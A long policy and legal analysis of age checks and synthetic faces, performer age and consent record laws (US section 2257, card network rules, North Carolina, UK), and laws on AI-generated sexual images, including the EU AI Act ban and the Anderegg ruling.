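Age estimation is more vulnerable to synthetic faces than a bank's selfie check, because the bank compares the face with the portrait on a document it can verify. A teenager trying to pass an age check can use any face that looks old enough, including an older brother's, a stranger's or a generated one. The software's estimate that a generated face looks 35 may be accurate, but the service is still deceived about the visitor's age.

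A liveness check can help detect a picture of an invented adult, but it doesn't help when a real adult does the check for a child, because that adult is alive and present.

Since the UK's age-check duties took effect in July 2025, users have reportedly passed the face checks on Reddit and Discord with images of an adult video game character, according to an association of law academics that responded to Ofcom's call for evidence. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, also reported the use of game avatars and of fake driving licenses generated online. It said that social media posts had encouraged others to copy these tricks, but that they typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened a safeguard. Its members sell age checks, so it has a reason to blame how services configure them. Ofcom also describes parents and older siblings completing checks for children.

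Nobody has a good estimate of how often minors get around age checks. In an Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around strong age checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Some respondents were probably reluctant to admit it.

Many services now have defenses against these tricks. Of the 29 in the sample that used face estimation, 25 told Ofcom that they had liveness detection, two took video selfies, and two were considering adding liveness detection. Some services limit the number of attempts, impose a waiting period, or withdraw the face option after repeated failures. After Ofcom contacted them, the dating services began adding buffer ages and liveness detection. Ofcom withholds most of the companies' names, so its report doesn't show which change followed which trick. As at a bank, liveness detection needs protection against injected video.

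Two features that services present as strengths may make cheating easier. Four services said their software always gives the same answer for the same input, so an image that works for one teenager should work for others unless the service notices the reuse. Two social media services said they process faces only on the user's phone, so they never hold a picture that someone could steal. But they then have to trust a result from a device the user controls, and they have no picture to examine later.

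### Credentials that prove only "over 18"

In July 2025 the European Commission published a design and prototype for an age verification app, which Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to pilot. The user first proves their age to an issuer, for example with a national electronic ID. The issuer gives the app a batch of digitally signed statements that the holder is over 18. When a website asks for proof, the app sends one of them, and the website checks the issuer's signature. The website does not learn the person's name or birth date, and the issuer does not learn which website they visited. The app uses each statement only once, so two websites can't tell from the statements that they had the same visitor.

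Some companies offer similar credentials, some of which use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Unlike a personhood credential, an age credential need not limit each person to one account.

A generated face doesn't help an attacker get into a website that accepts only these credentials, because the website checks a signature rather than a face. The attacker would have to deceive the issuer, which checks each person only rarely and can therefore demand stronger evidence, such as a passport chip. But the credential is only as reliable as the issuer's check. If an issuer relied on face estimation alone, a teenager who fooled it once could get into every website that accepts that issuer's credentials.

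The credential also doesn't show who is using it later. A father may enroll honestly and then leave his phone unlocked or lend it to his daughter. The app can require a fingerprint or face scan before it releases a statement, which helps if only his are registered on the phone. Strong privacy makes deliberate lending harder to detect, because websites that can't link statements to each other can't tell that a hundred teenagers have used one adult's credential. An issuer can limit the damage by giving each person fewer statements, but heavy users would have to renew more often.

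Few people so far choose to prove their age with a digital identity service. In Ofcom's sample, 12 of the 19 pornography services offered this option, but it accounted for 2% of completed checks. One provider withdrew it after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it.

### Australia's under-16 rule

The Australian government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before its ban began. The trial examined more than 60 products from 48 companies, and its final report in 2025 concluded that age checks could be private and effective, but that no single method suited every service. The ban has had a smaller effect than that conclusion might suggest.

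In March and April 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reported that 42.1% had an account on at least one restricted platform, down from 52.4% around the time the ban began, but 81.5% had used one in the past four weeks. So about 39% of the children seem to have used a restricted platform without having an account, perhaps by watching while logged out or borrowing someone else's login, neither of which involves passing an age check at sign-up.

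Another study found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still used social media six months into the ban, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*. These results don't show that the technology failed, because a platform may have used it badly or not at all. The government has blamed the platforms for slow compliance. In June 2026 it proposed doubling the maximum penalties and letting eSafety compel companies to show what they had done to keep under-16s out (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*).

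The ten most popular pornography sites in the UK now have age checks. But Ofcom found that 47% of the pornography services visited by 8- to 14-year-olds had none, so making existing checks more accurate would not protect children on those services.

### The privacy objection

Critics argue that age checks make adults hand over sensitive data to view legal material. Of the people who told Ofcom they would stop viewing online pornography because of concerns about proving their age, 75% worried that their personal information would not be protected. In October 2025 Discord disclosed a breach involving an outside customer service company that had used ID photographs to review appeals about age. The breach may have exposed the photographs of about 70,000 users.

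A site doesn't need to hold the data from an age check, because a specialist company can do the check, delete the picture and return only "pass" or "fail". Several pornography services told Ofcom that they receive nothing else. This is a good answer to the fear that a pornography site will keep a copy of someone's passport, but users have to trust the company to delete the data. It is also less reassuring for young adults, because a buffer age sends many of them from a face estimate to an ID check. The people whose IDs were exposed in the Discord breach had submitted them for a similar reason, to challenge a decision about their age.

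An age credential reduces the number of companies that need to see an ID, since many sites can rely on one issuer's check. A phone's operating system could do something similar. Baker (2026), in a post on the Open Rights Group's social network, questioned why Ofcom's list for 16-year-olds seemed to leave out the age signals that Apple, Google and Microsoft can supply. He argued that reusing a completed check would be more private than handing over more data. Ofcom has not yet accepted that such signals are reliable enough. Burt (2026) reported in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* that, in September 2026, Ofcom was investigating whether the device-level checks Aylo uses for Pornhub are "highly effective".

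## Records of the age and consent of people shown in sexual content

A pornography site that keeps children from watching also has to make sure that no children appear in its videos and that the adults in them consented. It can't tell this from the videos alone, because a 17-year-old may look 22 and a woman who was threatened before filming may smile throughout. Lawmakers and card companies therefore require written records based on checked documents. How these records work for synthetic content depends on whether a rule concerns the person filmed, the person whose face appears, or the figure on the screen.

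### The federal record

US federal law requires records of age and identity but not of consent. Section 2257 of the federal criminal code, as printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires anyone who produces a depiction of actual sexually explicit conduct to keep the ID and birth-date records described earlier.

The producer keeps the records, usually at his business premises, and the statute lets the Attorney General inspect them at all reasonable times. Every copy of the work, including every page of a website that shows it, must carry a statement of where the records are kept. The statute gives viewers no right to see the records.

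A producer who keeps no records, knowingly makes a false entry or refuses an inspection faces up to five years in prison. Someone who knowingly sells a film without the statement also commits an offense, but does not have to check whether the statement is true. Prosecutors can use the records in cases about child sexual exploitation, obscenity or false information, but not as evidence of other crimes.

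Section 2257A sets similar rules for simulated sex, such as a love scene in a feature film. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C §§ 2257- 2257A Certifications*, producers of these scenes can be exempt if they certify to the Attorney General that they already collect performers' identity information in the normal course of business.

The federal record covers only age and identity, so the record for a 25-year-old whom traffickers forced into a film can meet every requirement. The law's definition of producing includes publishing a picture or putting it on a website, but excludes hosting by a company that doesn't select or alter the content. A large platform that only hosts its users' videos may therefore have no duty to keep these records.

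Whether these sections cover generated pictures depends on a few phrases. Section 2257 lists a "digital image" separately from a "digitally- or computer-manipulated image of an actual human being" among the material it covers. A prosecutor who wanted to apply the section to explicit pictures of Emily Hart could therefore argue that a "digital image" need not show anyone real. But the section requires records about each performer, and the statute defines a performer as a "person portrayed". Section 2257 also applies only to actual sexual conduct, and nobody had sex to make a generated picture. Section 2257A covers simulated conduct, but its records also concern performers. The Justice Department describes both sections as covering depictions of "actual human beings".

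The history of section 2257's wording also suggests that it doesn't cover invented people. Congress added "computer generated image" to the section's definitions in 2003, then replaced them in 2006 with definitions that omit the phrase. This is not conclusive, since the new definitions still include "digital image" and legislators in 2006 were unlikely to have been thinking of today's image generators. But a producer can't examine the ID of someone who does not exist, so applying the section to invented people would ban explicit pictures of them. A court would probably want clearer wording before it read a record-keeping law as a ban.

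If section 2257 doesn't cover invented people, a missing record becomes harder to interpret. Under the original 1988 law, courts in some child exploitation prosecutions would presume that a performer without records was a minor unless the defendant showed otherwise. Congress removed the presumption in 1990, but a missing record was still a warning sign, because a lawful explicit film of real people normally had one. Today, an inspector who finds a realistic video without records may be looking at a crime or at a video with no real performers. Section 2257 doesn't require people who generate such videos to label them as generated or to keep evidence of how they made them.

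### What the card networks require

Card networks can enforce their rules without inspectors because a site that can't take card payments loses much of its income. The networks act through acquirers, the banks that connect merchants to the network.

Mastercard's *Protecting our network, protecting you* (Verdeschi, 2021) summarizes the new standards for adult content that the company announced in April 2021. An acquirer must certify that a seller of adult content has effective controls to monitor, block and remove illegal material. The seller must have documented proof of the age and identity of everyone depicted and everyone who uploads, as well as documented consent. It must review content before publication and resolve complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven business days. Anyone depicted must be able to ask for removal.

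Many platforms weren't sure whether Mastercard's new rules required them to collect papers for every person in every video. The Free Speech Coalition, the trade body of the American adult industry, sought clarification before the rules took effect that October. According to its *FSC Guidance on the New MasterCard Regs*, the platform checks the age and identity of the account holder, who keeps the documents and confirms that everyone in the content has consented. The platform needs a process for checking that the documents exist, but doesn't have to see them by default.

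The documents must show that the person agreed to be in the content, to its distribution online and, if viewers can download it, to downloading. In a dispute, the account holder must produce the documents or the platform must take the content down immediately. If the platform disagrees with a person's claim that their consent was invalid, the dispute can go to a neutral arbitrator. The trade body warned that banks have some freedom to interpret the rules, so some platforms may have to do more. Fanvue's rules, for example, require creators to hand over the ID and release form.

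Leaving age and consent records with the account holder reduces the number of companies that hold performers' IDs. But the account holder, who has the strongest motive to lie, then keeps the evidence until somebody complains, and a woman who doesn't know that a video of her is online won't complain.

Visa's *Combatting illegal activity* requires merchants to have records and procedures that can show that "every person depicted" is an adult and "consented to participate". Merchants must resolve complaints within five business days and remove illegal content immediately. If a merchant can't or won't comply, its acquirer must tell Visa and stop the merchant from taking Visa cards. Read literally, "consented to participate" covers filming but not necessarily publication. The trade body understands Mastercard's rules to treat consent to publication as a separate question.

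Visa also bans the use of its network to buy content, including computer-generated content, that depicts nonconsensual sexual behavior or child sexual abuse. Because the ban concerns the scene depicted, it applies even when the people shown are invented. LegitScript, a company that monitors merchants for payment firms, flags merchants that carry fictional depictions of nonconsensual sex as an elevated risk and reports those that mainly sell such material as violating Visa's program, according to Feebeck (2026), in *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*.

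Visa's record requirement is less clear for invented people, because Visa's statement does not define "person depicted". Visa's merchant codes, which identify only each merchant's type of business, offer a clue. Feebeck reports that Visa now requires code 5967 for adult content, including AI-generated adult content. Visa began enforcing the updated standards in late 2025. If Visa expects merchants to sell AI-generated adult content under this code, it presumably doesn't demand a birth date for every invented woman, since no seller could provide one. But the code would also cover a replica whose source person agreed, such as Lily Phillips's AI twin, so Visa could accept such replicas and refuse invented people. A bank also can't use the code to find out whether a particular woman on the site is real.

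### North Carolina's consent rules

North Carolina goes further than federal law by requiring websites themselves to collect evidence of consent. The rules are part of House Bill 805, which the governor vetoed on 3 July 2025. Legislators overrode the veto on 29 July, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Prevent Sexual Exploitation/Women and Minors* (2025). The bill also defined biological sex for state policy and restricted funding for gender transition, so the veto and override are little evidence of how much support the consent rules had.

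The North Carolina General Assembly's *Prevent Sexual Exploitation of Women and Minors Act* (2025) took effect on 1 December 2025. It applies to sexually oriented businesses online and to websites where a substantial portion of the material is harmful to minors. The operator may not publish a pornographic image, or let a user publish one, without verifying three facts about each individual appearing in it:

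- The individual was at least 18 when the image was created.
- The individual gave written evidence of consent for each sexual act they engaged in while it was being made.
- The individual gave written consent to the distribution of that specific image.

Consent to the acts does not imply consent to distribution, or vice versa. The consent form must contain the person's name, date of birth and signature, explain what coerced consent is, and state that the person can withdraw consent at any time. The operator also needs a government-issued photo ID with details that match the form.

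Under the Act, coerced consent includes consent obtained through fraud, undue influence or nondisclosure, or by exploiting someone's immigration status, pregnancy, disability or economic circumstances, among other things. This definition could be very broad, since many people take jobs because they need the money and the Act does not explain when offering a job becomes exploitation.

The form must also state that the person is at least 18, "unless no reasonable person could conclude" that they are under 30. This exception saves little work, because a 55-year-old must still provide a birth date and an ID. The exception is also the only part of the paperwork that depends on how somebody looks, so it is the only part an operator could complete for an invented person.

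The rules on removal are broader than the rules on publication. If a performer asks, the operator must remove the image within 72 hours, regardless of the performer's age or consent. If another person complains that someone shown in an image did not consent, the operator has 72 hours to check its records and remove the image if the records are inadequate. If any question arises about a performer's consent, the operator must take the image down temporarily. It must also stop anyone from uploading a removed image again, even in altered form.

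The Attorney General can fine an operator up to $10,000 a day for each image published in violation, starting 24 hours after giving notice. People shown without their consent can sue for $10,000 per image per day or their actual damages, whichever is greater. If a site left up 20 unlawful images of one woman for ten days, she could claim $2 million plus attorneys' fees. An operator that reasonably relied on verification materials that later prove defective is not liable if it removes the image within 24 hours of learning of the defect.

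### Two readings for an invented person

The Act's definition of a "visual depiction" includes any "computer-generated image or picture". A generated picture of an invented woman having sex is therefore a pornographic image under the Act. The operator's duties before publishing it depend on whether the woman is an "individual appearing" in it.

On one reading, a computer-generated picture of an invented woman shows no individual, so the operator has nobody to verify and can publish it without records. The Act treats an individual as somebody who can sign a form, hold an ID, withdraw consent and sue. It also requires consent to the acts the individual engaged in during the creation of the image, and an invented woman engaged in none. The words "computer-generated" still have a purpose on this reading, because they cover replicas and face swaps of real people.

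On the other reading, the woman on the screen is the individual appearing, because that is where a viewer sees her. The operator would have to verify her age and obtain her signature, which is impossible for an invented person, so it could not legally publish the picture. Supporters of this reading could point out that legislators expressly included computer-generated images and made no exception for invented people. This reading would also be easier to enforce, because nobody would need to work out whether a realistic woman exists.

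The interpretation that nobody appears in the pictures fits the law's text better. The other interpretation would turn a consent law into a ban on a whole category of pictures, though the text doesn't mention a ban, and would expose the law to a free speech challenge.

An operator that accepts content showing invented people takes a risk, because if a person shown turns out to be real, it has published them without any of the required records. The operator might argue that it reasonably relied on the uploader's statement that the person was artificial. But the Act lists only consent forms and IDs, and it is unclear from the Act whether such a statement counts as verification material. A cautious operator could ask for evidence of how the uploader made the picture, or refuse AI-generated content altogether. The Act could therefore keep much of this content off websites even if courts decide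 that the Act doesn't prohibit it.

### Britain's unused powers

The British government can now require pornography sites to check the age and consent of people shown, but it has not yet done so. Baroness Bertin, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed these checks in an independent review of online pornography. Biometric Update's *Age verification of performers, device level controls could improve UK porn controls* reported that she wanted performers to prove their age with several pieces of identification.

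On 2 March 2026 the House of Lords voted by 143 to 140, against the government's wishes, to add a proposal on online pornography to a criminal justice bill, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes what the proposal would have done. Publishing pornography online would have become an offense, with a maximum sentence of two years, unless somebody had verified that everyone featured had consented to publication and had checked, both before the content was made and before it was published, that they were all adults. Content already online would have had to feature only adults. Platforms that failed to verify age could have been fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

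The government agreed that vulnerable people needed more protection, but first wanted to decide who should have these duties and which regulator should enforce them. It replaced the proposal with a review and two powers to make regulations. One supporter of the proposal said in the Lords that they were "allergic" to reviews, but accepted one with a tight timetable (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The bill became law on 29 April.

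The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires ministers to report by 28 April 2027 on the role of internet services in verifying the age of people shown in pornography and their consent to its publication. The government appears not to have published the report yet. After reporting, ministers can either amend the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom already enforces, or create a separate scheme with its own regulator. Both options allow rules for when someone withdraws consent. The separate scheme could also cover foreign sites with a significant number of British users.

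The government has other work under way on pornography and image abuse that is easy to confuse with the review of performers' age and consent. A Ministry of Justice review of the criminal law on pornography will not assess age verification, according to Parallel Parliament's *Pornography*. On 2 December 2026 the ministry also opened an eight-week call for evidence on the abuse of women's images online. It expressly covers altered, synthetic and avatar-based images, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026).

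The Act's wording on records, "individuals appearing in pornographic content", raises the same question as North Carolina's: whether it covers invented people. Several new offenses in the same Act, including one on images of strangulation, apply if a reasonable person would think the people in the image were real. Parliament did not include this test, which covers realistic invented people, in the provisions on records. This suggests that the record rules are meant for real people, though ministers could settle the matter in the regulations.

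### One scene in three versions

Suppose a producer films Nina, who is 26, in a scene with three sexual acts. He publishes the scene as filmed and also makes a version in which software replaces her face. He then uses a generator to make a similar scene with an invented woman, without using pictures of anyone in particular. The table shows what he, or the site that publishes the scene, would need in each case. It leaves out Nina's partner, who needs the same records as she does.

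| Rules | Nina as filmed | Nina with a generated face | Invented woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections 2257 and 2257A | Nina's ID, names and date of birth | The same for Nina; arguably also for a real person whose face it is | Probably nothing |
| Mastercard and Visa | Proof of Nina's age, identity and consent | The same for Nina; probably also for a real person whose face it is | Probably no personal records; Visa's content bans and merchant code still apply |
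| North Carolina | Nina's ID, consent to three acts and consent to distribution | Nina's ID, consent to three acts and consent to distribution of this version; ID and consent to distribution from a real person whose face it is | Nothing on one reading; publication barred on the other |
| UK | Nothing yet; regulations could require checks on age and consent | Nothing yet; regulations could cover both people | Nothing yet; the powers probably don't extend to her |

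If software replaces Nina's face in a sex video with one that belongs to nobody, the producer must still keep records for Nina, and only for her, because the federal law covers computer-manipulated images of actual people. If the software copied the face from photographs of another woman, Claire, viewers will see what looks like Claire having sex, and neither woman can consent for the other.

The wording of these rules fits this pair awkwardly. Under North Carolina's law, Claire would have to be an adult, provide an ID and sign her consent to its distribution, but she engaged in no sexual acts to consent to. Under section 2257 she is arguably a "person portrayed" as engaging in sexual conduct, although the conduct was Nina's. Visa requires that every person depicted has consented to participate, but Claire is depicted and did not participate, and Nina, who did, may no longer be recognizable.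 The rules protect both women only if they are read to cover both, and a careful producer would keep records for each.

North Carolina requires consent to the distribution of a specific image, so a producer who makes several versions of a scene may need many consents. If he makes ten versions of Nina's scene with ten different faces, her consent to the three acts can cover all of them, but each version arguably needs its own consent to distribution, for a total of 13 consents from Nina. If three of the faces belong to real women, each must also consent to the distribution of her version, which brings the total to 16. The producer could put Nina's consents on one form if it identified each version. He couldn't ask her at the shoot to agree to any future use of her body, because that would not be consent to a specific image.

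Replacing a person's face can also put some pictures outside the North Carolina law. The law covers every image of sexual activity, but it covers nudity alone only if the person is reasonably identifiable, for example through facial recognition, a tattoo, the background or written confirmation from someone who made the image. If the producer photographs Nina nude and replaces her face, and nothing else identifies her, he may not need her consent under this law. The card networks' published rules contain no such exception.

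Dates cause another problem, because an ordinary performer record compares a birth date with the date of filming, but a face swap may use pictures from several years. Claire might be 20 when the producer makes the video but 15 in the photographs he copied. She would still literally meet North Carolina's condition that she was 18 when the pornographic image was created. Separate criminal laws on sexual images of minors may still apply, but the consent form has no place for the date of the source photographs, so the record alone would not show that she was 15 in them.

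### Objections and the case for removal on request

The adult industry objects most to the North Carolina rule that lets performers withdraw content they agreed to. The Free Speech Coalition, the industry's trade body, points out in *NC Law Invalidating Model Contracts Takes Effect December 1* that a site must remove a video at a performer's request even if the performer signed a valid release. The group also considers the law confusingly written and says it appears to contradict long-established legal principles and federal law, though the group does not identify which federal law.

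It also objects that the North Carolina law covers acts before 1 December 2025, so it can apply to old videos. A producer who filmed a scene in 2015 and followed the federal rules has proof of everyone's age, but probably no written consent to each act. Some of the performers may be dead or impossible to find, so a site might have to remove the video even though everyone in it was a willing adult.

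The law also puts performers' privacy at risk. Every site that carries a scene needs the legal names, birth dates and IDs of people who may use stage names to hide the work from their families or employers. Such files can leak, as the Discord breach showed for users' age checks, and these would be stored alongside sexual images.

Supporters of stronger rules point to the risk to performers. In the UK government's *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*, Baroness Bertin said that people who appear in pornography are at high risk of exploitation, coercion and violence. She wants platforms to be responsible for ensuring that everyone shown is a consenting adult who can withdraw that consent. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, which campaigns on behalf of survivors, welcomed the British call for evidence in December. It asked the government to listen to the most marginalized survivors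 and to look beyond criminal law to civil remedies and stricter regulation of online services. The coalition was commenting on image abuse in general, but its argument for looking beyond criminal law also applies to performers, because convicting a trafficker doesn't take his videos off the internet.

The two sides disagree partly about what a signature proves. Someone who can force a woman to perform three acts can also force her to sign for each of them, so North Carolina's more detailed forms would do little against serious coercion. They would help more in cases where a performer agreed to some acts and a producer pressed her into others on the day of filming. Removal on request protects even a woman whose records are complete, because she doesn't have to prove what happened before filming. However, producers and other performers can lose income from a scene that everyone in it freely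 made. A law could reduce that loss by letting a producer recover some of the fee from the performer who requests removal, but a coerced performer may never have received the fee, and the prospect of having to repay it could deter her from asking.

Removal on request also depends on whether a performer can show that she is in the video. If a producer replaced Nina's face and uploaded the result as fully AI-generated, the site would have no record of her. Under the North Carolina law, a question about her consent should at least get the video taken down temporarily. If she then proves that the body is hers, the site must also keep out altered versions, which could require it to recognize her body with a different face.

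## How the law decides whether a synthetic figure counts as a person

Unlike most record-keeping rules, some newer laws deal with generated figures directly. Some protect real people who are identifiable in the picture. Some require advertisers to disclose that a figure is not a real person. Others ban sexual images of children whether or not the child exists. Emily Hart, the invented nurse, has no rights under laws that protect identifiable people. A New York advertisement showing her would have to disclose that she is not real, and if she looked 15, explicit pictures of her would be illegal in many countries.

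### The EU ban on sexual images of identifiable people

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply an amendment to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, that bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, such as apps that "undress" people in photographs. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, unless that person has explicitly consented. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the amendment.

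Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the ban to real people by excluding nude material that does not depict identifiable natural persons, as well as cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. But the figure doesn't have to match the real person's appearance fully, so a man who puts a colleague's face on an invented body can't defend himself by saying the body doesn't look like hers. The recitals explain the ban but do not themselves create duties.

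Neither the ban nor recital 12 specifies who must be able to identify the person, or from what information. EU data protection law treats people as identifiable if someone could single them out even indirectly, for example by name. If courts use that definition, a caption with a woman's name and workplace could make her identifiable in a picture that only loosely resembles her. This reading fits the recital, which accepts an imperfect likeness, but a court could also require that the picture itself identify her.

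The ban applies to AI systems and their use, and does not directly require anyone to take down a picture. A company may not offer a system intended to make such material. It also may not offer one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable safeguards and the company corrects reported misuse. A general image generator that normally refuses such requests can therefore be legal even if one user gets around the refusal. A system built for explicit images of real people needs a reliable way to collect their consent.

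Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the prohibited material on purpose, so accidental generation doesn't count. The AI Act calls users who have duties under it "deployers", and its definition excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager at home who uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate is probably outside the ban, although the company that offered him the app may not be. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law.

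Face swaps are harder to classify because of an exception for material that is already explicit. A system does not count as manipulating such material if it neither exposes more of anyone's intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. The recital's examples are harmless edits, such as changing the background or brightness. But when a producer puts Claire's face on Nina in a sex video, the acts and the exposed body stay the same, so he could try to rely on the exception. The better reading is that the system has generated a new video of Claire having sex. Otherwise the exception would permit face-swapped pornography, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. Nina's position is weaker, because viewers may no longer be able to identify her and the edit exposes no more of her body.

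### The Take It Down Act and the NO FAKES bill

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law from 2025, covers the publication of intimate images, not the systems that make them. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memo for state lawmakers, counts seven offenses in the act, including threats to publish. The offenses cover authentic pictures and "digital forgeries", which are intimate depictions of an identifiable individual made or altered with AI or other technology. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. Offenses involving minors are easier to prove and carry higher maximum penalties.

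The Act's definition of a digital forgery is narrower than the EU's idea of realism. It covers a picture only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic picture of the individual. A crude fake may not qualify even if everyone knows whom it is meant to show. A defendant might also argue that a picture with a prominent "AI-generated" label falls outside the definition. That argument would be harder under the EU ban, where realism depends on how credibly the material depicts the person's face, voice or body.

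To be identifiable under the Act, someone must appear at least partly in the picture, and it must show their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. If the producer replaces Nina's face but leaves a distinctive tattoo visible, she is arguably still an identifiable individual in the video.

The NO FAKES bill would go beyond sexual images and give every American a property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others. The 2025 version defined a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual's voice or likeness. Legislators introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced it on 18 June, according to *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) by the law firm CMS. The bill still needed to pass the full Senate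 and the House. CMS reports penalties of $5,000 per work for individuals and $25,000 for companies, and says online services could owe up to $750,000 per replica.

Free speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, urged the committee not to advance the bill in its current form. Senator Ted Cruz raised similar concerns and cited Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles with AI-generated videos of himself as Batman and Luke Skywalker. The example is weak because a law that requires a person's consent would not stop a candidate from using his own likeness. The concern is stronger for satire that depicts an opponent. The bill has exceptions for protected speech, but a platform that receives a complaint would have to decide quickly whether one applied.

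British law gives people no general right to their own likeness. CMS explains that performers' rights apply to a recording of a performance, so they may not help a singer whose cloned voice performs an entirely new song. The UK government is considering a new right over digital replicas.

### New York's disclosure law

New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising covers generated figures that viewers would not recognize as any real performer. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement and actually knows that it contains such a figure must conspicuously disclose that. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

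Broadcasters and publishers that merely carry the advertisement aren't liable. The law also exempts audio advertisements and the use of AI only to translate what a human performer says. Advertisements for films, games and similar works are exempt if they use the figure in the same way the work does.

Because the law requires actual knowledge, a company that buys a finished advertisement has little reason to ask how the agency made it. The penalties are also small for a national brand, although they could add up if courts counted each advertisement as a separate violation. Still, a disclosure law has an advantage when nobody real is shown, because it doesn't need a victim. The duty falls on the advertiser, who usually knows whether there was a shoot.

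An advertiser must disclose that a generated model is synthetic if she resembles nobody. A model who clearly resembles a famous actress falls outside the definition of "synthetic performer", so this law requires no label. The actress might then sue under New York's separate law on the commercial use of a person's likeness, but customers who don't recognize her wouldn't be told that the picture is synthetic.

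The EU AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, which it defines as content that resembles *existing* persons, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. An ordinary advertisement showing an entirely invented model may therefore not need a label under this rule, though it may need one in New York.

### Figures who look like children

The EU's new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent, because a child, unlike an adult, can't consent to a sexual image. The ban applies even if the child isn't identifiable, and its recitals cover "wholly or partially synthetic material". Exceptions remain for activities that national law permits, such as criminal investigations and tests of whether an AI system complies with the ban.

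The ban takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive, which includes sexual material showing a person who appears to be a child. Britain's Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings and other non-photographic images, and expressly includes imaginary children. It treats a figure as a child if the image predominantly gives the impression of a child.

These laws use apparent age because an invented figure has no birth date. An age stated in its profile is no evidence, since the maker could have written any number. A real 19-year-old who looks 15 can show an ID, and the directive lets member states exempt material if the person was in fact an adult. The maker of an invented figure has no such document, so he bears the whole risk that a court will think the figure looks like a child. Age estimation software has no true age to be checked against, and its estimate may differ from the impression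 of a judge or jury.

American law gives less weight to apparent age, because the First Amendment protects some images of invented people. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children even if they were not obscene, mainly because producing and circulating them harms real children. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that an image made without a child records no abuse.

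Congress replaced the provision in 2003 with two narrower rules:

- The definition of child pornography now covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. A defendant can generally escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the image.
- Section 1466A of the federal criminal code bans obscene depictions of minors, including drawings, and expressly does not require that the minor exist. A work is obscene if, judged as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

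A separate part of the definition covers pictures altered to show an identifiable real child. The 2002 decision left this part in place, and lower courts have applied it because such pictures can harm a real child.

### The Anderegg case

Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg under section 1466A with using an image generator to produce realistic sexual images of children and sending some to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. A federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge but let the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor go ahead. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. The opinion by Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material in one's own home.

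In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states ban possession of abuse images at home to protect the children in them. The government therefore needed another justification for banning generated images. It argued that abusers could use them to groom children, that they could normalize abuse, and that a ban would shrink the market for real material. The full opinion, as reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), concludes that the Supreme Court rejected the same arguments in 2002. The Court had left room for stronger evidence of a link to abuse, but the government largely repeated its old case. The judges searched the research themselves, but the results were inconclusive. For example, a 2021 study found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense, but this doesn't show that the images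 caused it.

The government also argued that prosecutors can no longer prove that a picture shows a real child, so protecting generated images would protect real abusers. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2002 too, but it has grown stronger. Lee wrote separately, joined by one of the other two judges, that the courts would benefit from new guidance. He noted that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If generators create demand for real images as training material, the reasoning that allowed a ban in *Osborne* could apply again. Finding such images in a dataset doesn't establish that demand, and the record didn't let the judges decide the point.

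The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 1.5 million reports related to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to the North Dakota Legislature. The reports include attempts to generate images by uploading a file or typing a prompt, so the total doesn't show how many images exist or how many depict real children. But it suggests how often investigators may have to work out whether there is a real child to find.

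If prosecutors must prove that the child in an abuse image is real, an abuser can claim that his photographs are computer-generated. If defendants must prove that the child is invented, a court may convict someone who made an image of no real child but kept no record of how he made it. A complete ban on realistic abuse images would avoid both problems, but in the United States it would require the Supreme Court to change its position.

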